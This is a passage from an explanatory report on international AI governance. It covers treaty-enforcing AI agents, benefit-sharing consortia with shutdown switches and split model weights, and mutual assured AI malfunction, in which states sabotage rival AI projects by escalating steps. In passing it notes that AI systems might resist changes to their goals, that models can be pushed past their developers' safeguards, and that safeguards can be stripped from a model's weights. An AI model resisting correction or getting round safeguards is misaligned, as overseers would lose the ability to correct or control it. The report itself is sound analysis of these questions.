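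A rough check gives a similar figure. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. With a 75 percent chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe, and a risk of about 11 percent lowers that to 1. If the leader is 95 percent sure of winning, the risk has to be about 30 percent to do the same. Joint control therefore works best if it begins while the race is close and stops either side from getting far ahead. If a leader gains a decisive advantage anyway, it probably won't need the shared chips.

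### Building the promise into AI systems

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI might itself make binding commitments possible. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that follow a state's instructions but check each plan against a particular treaty before acting, and refuse to carry out any plan that would break it. A government that relied on such agents to run its economy and armed forces would find some breaches very hard to carry out. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could produce "nearly irrevocable commitments" to share the benefits of AI.

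A government may find it harder to make believable promises than it does today if its AI agents are loyal to it but indifferent to the law. Human officials might refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution, but these agents would not restrain the government in this way. *Law-Following AI 3* likewise argues that lawless agents make it harder for states to commit, before AGI, to what they will do after it.

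A government can default on a sharing treaty by doing nothing, so the treaty would need agents that have a duty to send the payments as well as to refuse forbidden actions. One way to do this would be to use "treaty bots", the term in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) for third-party systems that verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties. A bot that controlled the money could pay the recipient without the leader's permission.

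None of this is reliable yet. It assumes that an AI can reason about a treaty and decide to refuse an illegal action, and *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies that assumption as a technical gap. Patell and Guest note that people can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that anyone with a model's weights, as the leader would have for its own models, can cheaply remove some kinds of safeguard. The promise would also have to survive each new generation of AI, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. But a system that resists changes to its goals is dangerous if those goals are wrong.

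Even a perfect commitment device could do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments made through AI could prevent people from changing course in a crisis and make extortion easier. AI good enough to enforce a treaty might also arrive only when the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage. The trailing state would then have to decide whether to race or attack before it could see the device work.

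### Whether Russia would believe it

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals could not trust the only state with superintelligence. They write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

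Russia is a particularly hard case. Hendrycks and Khoja describe its domestic AI programme as weak, so it has little to gain from racing and little AI development to give up. They suggest such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A share of the benefits would mainly reward Russia for not attacking, which may not be enough if it fears for its nuclear deterrent.

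Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust. Russia might also be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one against Russia. If Russia puts the chance of each at 50 percent, given that the ones before it hold, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. If American promises and safeguards cut Russia's estimate that the United States would use its advantage against it to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent. That might be low enough for Russia to prefer waiting to war, even though it still doesn't trust the United States. The reassurance may only have to last until Russia catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

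The United States could also provide benefits that don't depend on its later goodwill. It could pay cash and build infrastructure before its AI project reached a dangerous stage. It could help Russia defend itself against cyberattacks, or share early-warning systems that would make a surprise attack on Russia's nuclear forces harder. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons designed to fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure Russia only if it could verify their design and the rest of the American arsenal were not enough for a first strike.

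Russia would have reason to suspect any defensive system from the United States, since it might contain a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie, who discuss the same fear about AI chips, suggest that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another, or that each side could supply its own version of a critical part, with the device locking if the two versions gave different results. Similar methods might work for some defensive technology, but they would require a lot of cooperation between governments that deeply distrust each other.

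A defence that works today may fail against a weapon not yet invented. Aarne and Petrie point out that, by the time such weapons are in development, the trailing state may be too far behind to bargain. They therefore expect trailing states to push early for guarantees that preserve the balance of power, and leading states to prefer promising only that they won't threaten anyone's sovereignty.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that Russia would have little reason to rely on a promise alone. Their objection is weaker against a package that Russia can use to defend itself before the United States gains its advantage, particularly if Russia doubts that the advantage will be decisive. But if Russia is convinced that superintelligence will defeat any defence, no share of the benefits will make it safe, and it would need a way to stop the United States from gaining that advantage.

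### A recipient that keeps racing in secret

The leader has to worry about cheating too. A trailing state might accept the payments, close its best-known data centres and continue developing AI elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check known AI projects and make sure that there were no others. Patell and Guest consider both difficult, and the search for hidden projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

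Aarne and Petrie list several ways to cheat, including making chips in secret, tampering with protected ones and stockpiling ordinary ones. A government could also claim that some chips had gone missing. If the chips needed regular digital licences to operate, other states could ask for proof that the missing ones were no longer getting them. To catch tampering in the factory, inspectors could take apart a random sample of new chips. If a batch of 1,000 chips had been compromised, testing one in every thousand new chips would give a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. Secretly training a frontier model would require many chips, but extracting a shared model from its protected hardware might require breaking into only one, so in this respect the leader would be safer sharing money than sharing a model.

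The earlier example, in which an honest recipient gets 50 and an open race is worth 35, shows roughly how good detection must be. Suppose the leader always pays an honest recipient, and a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. If the recipient isn't caught, cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. If the leader catches it and stops paying, the two states return to an open race. Cheating is therefore worth more than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. But if the leader has already paid the whole share and can't take it back, the recipient keeps the money even if it is caught.

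The recipient wants benefits that the leader can't take back, while the leader wants to be able to stop them if the recipient cheats. They could compromise by making each payment permanent but releasing it only after an inspection. If either side broke the deal, the other would lose about one payment, although the recipient would also have fallen further behind while its programme was paused.

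## Consortium proposals that trade benefit shares for national projects

With staged payments, each state keeps its own AI programme, even if it pauses it. Several proposals go further and have states give up their national projects, or accept limits on them, in return for a share in a project they run together. Members would already own part of the joint project, and might also have votes, staff and equipment in it, so they would not have to wait for the leader to send money after it had won.

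### One project in place of many

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which a single, highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations and expects it to be lowered as algorithms become more efficient. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Any state could join, and the United States and China might lead the project together. Few people would have access to the research, and scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet.

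People often call a joint project of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund together. The name is used both for joint development of the most powerful AI and for a joint safety research laboratory, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. That project would study models obtained from companies, and no state would have to give up its own work. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, classes a CERN for AI as a variant of monopoly, in which one project controls advanced AI. That description fits joint development much better than a safety laboratory. A state left outside has as much to fear from a group of countries that could defeat its armed forces as from one country that could.

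*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than a physics laboratory because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. They received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, an additional 8.5 percent was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and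 launches.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent, which its author calls a work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Very large companies and other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, and would have to show that the run was not producing an AI able to automate AI research.

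The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing which company builds the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

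A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. Besides receiving its small share of the profits, it could buy access to some models, trade in AI products, and rely on a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of these benefits.

### Sharing without a single project

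Other designs leave national or private projects in place. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and distributes it to countries that could not afford to develop it. More speculatively, they suggest giving a state access only if it accepts stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with its own strong AI might also help stabilize a race between great powers, since a state that fell behind its rival could still turn to the coalition.

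O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a bargain in which members would regulate their own frontier AI to common safety standards, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among cash, cheap access to models, computing power to run them, and help adapting them to local needs. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so each government would apply the standards at home, and outside experts and other members would check its compliance.

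Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes building on existing arrangements. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide would buy shares in them, perhaps capped at 20 percent for any one country. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

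In July 2025 China's government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and spread access to AI, particularly in developing countries. As announced, the plan did not involve members giving up national projects, so it is more like the Collaborative than MAGIC.

| Design | Who may join | What members give up | Who controls the models | What outsiders face |
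|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state | All advanced AI development of their own | The joint facility | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other states and large companies | Large training runs without approval | The project, with an American majority of votes | Benefits if they keep to the limit, no AI trade if they don't |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Most states, perhaps not aggressive ones | Nothing, or some freedom over regulation and military AI | The partnership and its suppliers | No access to its systems |
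| Chips for Peace | Allied democracies first, then most willing states | Freedom to regulate loosely | Companies and governments, under common standards | No advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing or risky models |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares | The host gives up the option of seizing the company | The company, under the host's laws | Nothing, unless the host restricts exports |

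### When a state would join

A state has reason to join only if its share, discounted by its doubts about being paid, is worth more than what it could get with its own project. If q is the chance that the consortium pays, the participation condition is

q × (value of the share) + (1 − q) × (value if the consortium defaults) ≥ value of staying out

The condition has to hold for each member separately. Suppose a leader, a close rival and a small state could together run a project worth 120, after costs. If they fail to agree, the leader's own project is worth 50 to it and the rival's is worth 30. The small state has no project, but it can buy AI services worth 4 to it. These add up to only 84, because racing wastes money and raises the risk of catastrophe, so all three could do better together. The last column gives each state what it could get alone plus a third of the 36 units they gain by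 cooperating.

| State | Value of staying out | Equal share | Share by bargaining strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50 | 40 | 62 |
| Close rival | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Small state | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 120 | 120 |

Equal shares fail because the leader gets 40 and can have 50 by going alone. If it leaves, the others lose the member that makes the project valuable. The leader would accept 40 if it were more afraid of racing and valued its own project at only 35 because it expected to lose control of the AI. MAGIC's appeal depends on this kind of fear. Hausenloy and colleagues want its benefits distributed "equitably" but give no formula, and they leave political feasibility aside.

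Dividing shares by bargaining strength satisfies every state, at least while none doubts that the payments will be made. But it rewards a state for racing before the talks begin. Suppose the rival spends 5 on a crash programme that raises the value of its own project from 30 to 42. The closer race lowers the value of the leader's project from 50 to 44. The three states now gain only 30 by cooperating, so each gets 10 more than it could have alone. The rival's share rises to 52, which leaves it 5 better off after paying for the programme. The leader's share drops to 54 and the small state's to 14, although the joint project is worth no more than before. The leader can foresee this, so it has a strong incentive to start its own crash programme.

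Intelsat avoided this problem by basing votes on international telephone traffic, which no country could increase by building rockets. The measure still reflected American strength. Domestic calls counted if they covered more than 2,000 kilometres, so the United States got extra votes for its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought's formula for countries in good standing, based partly on population, would offer a strong rival very little. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent of the equity without investing. In the example, that share is worth about 1 to a rival that could have 30. Even if the rival also bought the whole 23 percent on offer, it would have less than 29.

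Buying shares in Bostrom's companies would not satisfy the rival either. His illustrative cap of 20 percent would limit the rival to 24. Even that figure overstates the benefit, because a buyer who pays the market price has already paid for the gains that other investors expect. Bostrom accepts that share ownership is not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their projects. He hopes it would make them hurry less, and thinks it might be enough if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

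Doubt about payment makes each of these bargains harder to reach. Suppose the leader runs the consortium and is sure of its own share, while the other two states see a 60 percent chance of being paid and expect nothing otherwise. The rival now needs a promise of 50 to match what it could get alone, and the small state needs almost 7. Adding the leader's 50 brings the total to about 107, which is still within the project's value of 120. If the other two see only a 40 percent chance, the rival needs 75 and the small state 10, which raises the total to 135. In this example, no division of the 120 will bring in all three states if the other two put the chance of payment below about 49 percent.

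Forethought suggests that states could find it easier to agree because even a small fraction of the gains from AGI would be worth an enormous amount. Like the earlier argument from abundance, this does little to persuade a state that fears the leader.

### Why the leader might agree

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. It had the technology, and COMSAT, the company Congress created to do the work, easily raised $200 million from investors. Washington chose a joint system because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because the likely alternative was a private monopoly that would have served mostly rich countries. Imposing a system on the rest of the world would have defeated these aims. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and accepted the best terms they could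 get.

American allies have more leverage over AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and O'Keefe reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. Forethought's 2026 proposal lists what the allies could offer the United States, including money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the allies' money could matter. The allies could also threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or build their own project. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on American data centres.

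The proposal leaves Taiwan off the list of founders in the hope that China will be more willing to join. This weakens the founders' control over the chip supply. Their leverage over the United States may also be temporary, because it shrinks once the United States makes its own advanced chips or owns enough of them to build AGI.

American leaders' beliefs about AI also matter. Forethought imagines that they might see it as a technology on the scale of electricity, in which case cost-sharing is a good argument and drastic threats from allies are implausible. They might instead expect AI to improve itself very quickly. Allies would then be more desperate and their threats more believable, and the US would give up more for safety and a secure lead, but it would also have more to gain from keeping AGI to itself. Giving the US a majority of the votes is meant to overcome its reluctance to share,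 but it makes the project less reassuring to everyone else.

### Leaks and early exits

A joint project gives more people access to secrets. MAGIC would limit this by letting most members join the ban and share the benefits without taking part in the most advanced research. Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that lets a smaller, more predictable model match a larger one. Outsiders who obtained it could use it to make the largest models far more capable. The Frontier AI Collaborative has a similar problem, since the systems best able to defend against dangerous AI would probably be general and powerful enough to be misused.

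Members can also learn a lot and then leave. In the example, the rival joins for a share of 42 because its own project is worth 30. If it learns enough in two years as a member to make its own project worth 50, the share is no longer enough to keep it in. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state defect and take chips and model weights with it. He proposes expelling the defector and cutting off its supply of hardware and software, which works best against a state that can't make chips. The consortium can also keep the weights and give members access to the models over the internet. But a member that learns little has less reason to value its membership and is less able to check that the others are complying.

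The leading country is the member best placed to leave a consortium. In Forethought's draft, half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the company doing the work would probably be American. The draft therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the data centres. It also divides the encrypted weights among the founders, if that is technically possible, so that six of the nine must agree before anyone can use them. Under these terms, six other founders could use the weights without American consent, which the United States might find hard to accept.

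These measures would make a sudden American takeover much harder. They would do less to prevent a slower exit, in which the United States used the same engineers to train a new model in data centres that have no switch. The partners would probably notice, since a project that size is hard to hide, but they would still need a way to stop it.

### Who captures the project

A state might also take control of the consortium without leaving it. COMSAT managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, and an AGI consortium would depend at least as heavily on its contractor. The contractor's staff who understand the system could shape decisions that governments only vote on. To limit this risk, Forethought's draft requires a supermajority to choose the contractor and rules out an AI loyal to any single country or person. Members would need to be able to test for such loyalty before the AI was in charge of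 much.

Intelsat became less American over time. The allies accepted the first agreement in exchange for a promise of new terms later, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. This is an encouraging precedent for promises by a leading state, but the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink and knew its bargaining position would weaken. Forethought concedes that Washington may be less willing to trade away later influence over AGI if American dominance is growing. The 2026 draft could put off permanent terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the other members might have nothing left to bargain with.

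In Bostrom's model, the danger is that the host government seizes the company or forbids it to sell abroad. He wants some data centres placed in other countries and ownership spread among powerful people at home and overseas, who would lose money if the government did either. Property rights are also older and better tested than any new treaty body. However, he thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves partly by creating jobs in many political districts. An AGI company could be extremely profitable, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment.

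### Outsiders and the Baruch Plan

Of the five designs in the table, only Open Global Investment can operate without action against outsiders, because it lets them race. MAGIC fails if one capable state trains a forbidden model, and the other three lose much of their value. The usual proposal for preventing this is to control chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an agreement that would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation. Access to those chips would also be the main incentive to join.

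Such controls help meet the participation condition by making it worse to stay out. If they cut the value of the rival's own project from 30 to 20, a rival that puts the chance of payment at 60 percent needs a promise of about 33 instead of 50. But they have less effect on a country that makes its own chips. O'Keefe writes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. None of the proposals fully explains what members should do if a state with its own chips goes ahead with its own project. Hausenloy and colleagues leave the rules for enforcing their ban to others, and Forethought's draft leaves enforcement to a two-thirds vote.

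The United States tried to answer this question for nuclear weapons in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an Atomic Development Authority. Ho and colleagues mention this authority as a model for their Collaborative. It would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and spread the peaceful benefits. Baruch drew on an earlier American report, which had suggested placing the authority's plants in many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no great advantage and would give the others warning. Forethought's proposal to scatter data centres follows the same reasoning.

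Baruch added swift penalties for states that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union did not consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

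For Moscow, the participation condition was far from met. Its share would have been mostly civilian nuclear power, through an authority in which America's friends would have had a majority. The alternative was a bomb that Soviet scientists were already working on, with help from spies inside the American project. The threat of punishment didn't make joining the better option, because Moscow expected America's friends to decide who deserved punishment. An AGI consortium with an American majority would put China in much the same position.

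## How mutual assured AI malfunction is supposed to work

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts from a case the consortium proposals leave open, where a state with its own chips goes ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM is meant to deter a state without requiring it to join anything, as long as it believes that its rivals would disable its project before it could finish.

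### Why a rival would act, and why that might deter

A state that builds superintelligence could use it to overpower its rivals, or could lose control of it, which could endanger every state. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have a reason to intervene in either case. A leading state therefore can't reassure its rivals just by making its AI safer, because an AI that obeys the state more reliably is also a more reliable weapon.

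Rivals also have the means to intervene, because the largest AI projects are hard to hide and most AI labs have lax security. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A state could try to bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and the project would still be vulnerable to other sabotage. Protecting the project would also take time and money away from the race.

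A state that understands all this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, so it shouldn't make one. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the threat changes its decision. Suppose a state values its current position at 50. It could start an intelligence recursion, with AI designing its own successors. If nobody interferes, the recursion has a 60 percent chance of bringing dominance, worth 100, and a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, worth 0. That makes it worth 60, so the state goes ahead. Now suppose that rivals might disable the project early, leaving the state with 40 because it has wasted a great deal of money. If s is the chance that they succeed, the recursion is worth

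60(1 − s) + 40s = 60 − 20s

The bid stops being worthwhile once s passes 0.5, and at 0.8 it is worth only 44. This result depends on a failed bid wasting money. If failure left the state with 50, as if it had never tried, the bid would be worth making at any s below 1, which is the basis of one common objection to MAIM.

The threat covers only some advanced AI. Hendrycks gave examples in a podcast interview for Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). An AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons would worry all the great powers, giving them reason to cooperate in restricting it. An AI that threatened a rival's nuclear deterrent would be more likely to provoke sabotage. States could keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

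The main red line, the act that triggers a response, is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to stop it. Critics doubt both this timing and the usefulness of the red line.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". They arrange a state's options on an escalation ladder, from the least severe to the most:

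1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how close it is to finishing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** The state secretly damages the project so that it fails or produces a weaker AI. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The state disrupts the project in a way that the rival can't miss.
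4. **Physical strikes.** The state attacks data centres with conventional weapons.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless", since he expects cyberattacks to be enough. Physical strikes remain an option in case less severe measures fail.

A step up the escalation ladder can slow the rival's project and warn the rival that worse will follow. Covert sabotage is much better at slowing the project than at warning the rival, because engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage itself deters. That seems right for a state deciding whether to begin a project. But a state that is already racing can take sabotage as a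 warning only if it knows that someone attacked it and can guess why.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think the ladder would be useful against a state determined to build superintelligence at any cost. If rivals reserve their most serious threats for a recursion, the state has a reason to choose a slower and less dangerous method. If it prepares for an attack instead, it has less to spend on research. If it keeps strengthening its defences and refusing to talk after several warnings, its rivals learn that it is probably seeking dominance, and can justify stronger measures. So even if MAIM doesn't persuade the state to give up, it might still help by changing how the state pursues superintelligence.

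### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither attacks because it expects retaliation. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, since afterwards may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. Strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. Disabling a project that might make a rival dangerous later is closer to prevention, and the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage".

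Timing affects whether a threat is believable. A government whose cities have been destroyed gains little by destroying its enemy's cities, so the enemy might doubt that it would retaliate. Sabotaging a threatening AI project removes the danger, or at least delays it, so a government has an obvious reason to carry out its threat. But it has that reason whether or not the rival has crossed a red line. A nuclear power can also wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates, while a state under MAIM has to judge an unfinished project, often with poor information.

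MAD and MAIM also require states to leave different things exposed. MAD requires each side's population to remain vulnerable and some of its nuclear weapons to be able to survive a first strike. MAIM requires the AI projects themselves to remain vulnerable. Protecting a missile silo can therefore make nuclear deterrence more stable, but protecting a data centre in the same way would weaken MAIM.

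Hendrycks and his co-authors were not always clear about the difference. The conclusion of their paper refers to a "retaliatory response", and in a TIME op-ed published the same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that destabilising projects should "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja were more precise in their September 2025 essay, where they wrote that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but in their account MAIM would only have to hold for "some years", until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

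### Keeping the standoff stable

To help maintain nuclear deterrence, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It limited missile defences, partly because a country protected from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach a similar understanding not to harden their data centres against attack. In the example, if hardening cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of a recursion rises from 44 to 54 and the bid is worthwhile again. A rival that sees the construction begin may decide to attack before it is finished. Although hardening is expensive and slow, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of it could cause alarm, so an explicit agreement would help.

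Hendrycks takes the same view of computer security. He told Frazier that making AI companies secure against a superpower would take many years, make them less competitive and leave the world less stable. But the strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter compares the protection model weights need to that of classified intelligence. A company would therefore need security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for a rival great power to get through. This standard is hard to meet because the methods a state uses to break in can leak or be copied.

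The other measures are meant to stop sabotage from turning into a war, or from hitting the wrong target.

Rivals would agree in advance on an escalation ladder, which sets out what each kind of attack means and what might provoke it. Without that shared understanding, a government might mistake a cyberattack on one AI project for the start of a general war. Each side also has to know that the other is ready to sabotage its project, or the threat won't deter it.

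Hendrycks wants states to get better at cyberattacks, because a state that can reliably stop a project with one has less reason to use missiles. He also wants states to spy on one another's projects more effectively, so that they know which ones are dangerous.

**Remote data centres.** An attack on a data centre or its power supply could cut off electricity to a nearby city. Hendrycks wants to apply the Cold War strategy of "city avoidance", which meant aiming at military bases instead of cities, so that MAIM doesn't become "mutually assured human destruction". Building data centres far from cities would reduce civilian deaths and therefore the pressure on the victim's government to retaliate.

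Most data centres run ordinary services, and inspections would help rivals avoid destroying one of these by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. They also imagine AI inspectors that could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project obeyed the rules, without revealing trade or military secrets. States would probably resist such intrusive checks, but the prospect of sabotage gives them a reason to prove that their projects are harmless.

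**Joint off-switches.** If rivals had an agreed way to shut down a project, they could stop it without attacking anything. One of Aarne and Petrie's chip designs would allow this by letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power. This may be the hardest measure to accept, since a state would have to let a rival switch off computers its economy might depend on.

**Control of AI chips.** Deterrence assumes that the target cares about losing its project and can weigh the risks. A terrorist group or a reckless government might not. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the great powers to cooperate against chip smuggling, so that only states that threats can influence have the chips needed for a recursion.

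A government could improve its cyberattacks or move its own data centres on its own. An agreed escalation ladder requires talks, and inspections and shared switches require extensive cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM has weaker and stronger versions. The minimal version needs no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a way to move from the minimal version to the more stable ones, because wary states would be unlikely to agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop cheating.

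The stronger versions of MAIM, with regular inspections and a working off-switch, would rely less on sabotage. They would resemble an arms control treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. The weaker version is much closer to what great powers might do anyway, but it has fewer protections against mistakes.

### A forecast or a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that great powers will disable any AI project that seems about to give a rival dominance, and they recommend that states accept this situation and manage it. Readers have emphasised different parts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the paper mainly as a forecast. On its advocacy site, the Center for AI Safety promotes the wider strategy as something policymakers "must put into action". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* combines the two,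 saying that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance".

The original paper is inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the AI superpowers' situation, its executive summary says they are approaching it, and an appendix says that it "may soon exist". The appendix also denies that the paper advocates attacks. In TIME, the authors wrote that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as countries recognised the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious in the Lawfare interview, where he said he was "describing where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was thinking in these terms.

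The more cautious versions are more plausible. AI projects were already vulnerable to sabotage in March 2025, but vulnerability deters a state only if it expects its rivals to exploit it when the project goes too far. If Beijing and Washington had not yet discussed such a threat, it could hardly have restrained either of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja clear up much of the confusion. They call the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack when they think they must, perhaps too early or on bad intelligence. MAIM's escalation ladders, inspections and red lines are meant to turn this into deterrence, in which the expectation of an attack usually makes it unnecessary. The original authors do not appear to have revised the proposal in 2026, so Hendrycks and Khoja's essay remains the fullest later account of it.

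On this reading, a government could accept the forecast and still reject the advice. It might agree that China would try to sabotage an American attempt at recursive AI self-improvement, and conclude that the United States should harden its data centres as fast as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a heavily protected and secret race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. A government could also doubt the forecast but adopt some of the measures. Building data centres away from cities or agreeing to inspections might be worthwhile even if nobody had yet decided to attack.

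## Whether a threat of sabotage would deter

A state will give up a bid for superintelligence only if it believes that its rivals would notice the bid and wreck it, and that losing the project would leave it worse off than never having tried. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) breaks this down into seven conditions, drawing on the work of Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Its conditions are:

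1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Rivals can monitor the red line.
3. Rivals can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Rivals are credibly able to carry out their threat.
5. Rivals are credibly willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state hopes to gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks that MAIM describes the rivalry between states correctly but is unlikely to deter them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this and several other criticisms in their essay.

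### A red line that states approach gradually

MIRI thinks MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, leaves very little margin for error. Rivals would tolerate AI that writes software on its own, but the same AI might soon produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years. That might be long enough for a rival that had already prepared an attack, but not for one that still had to convince its own leaders.

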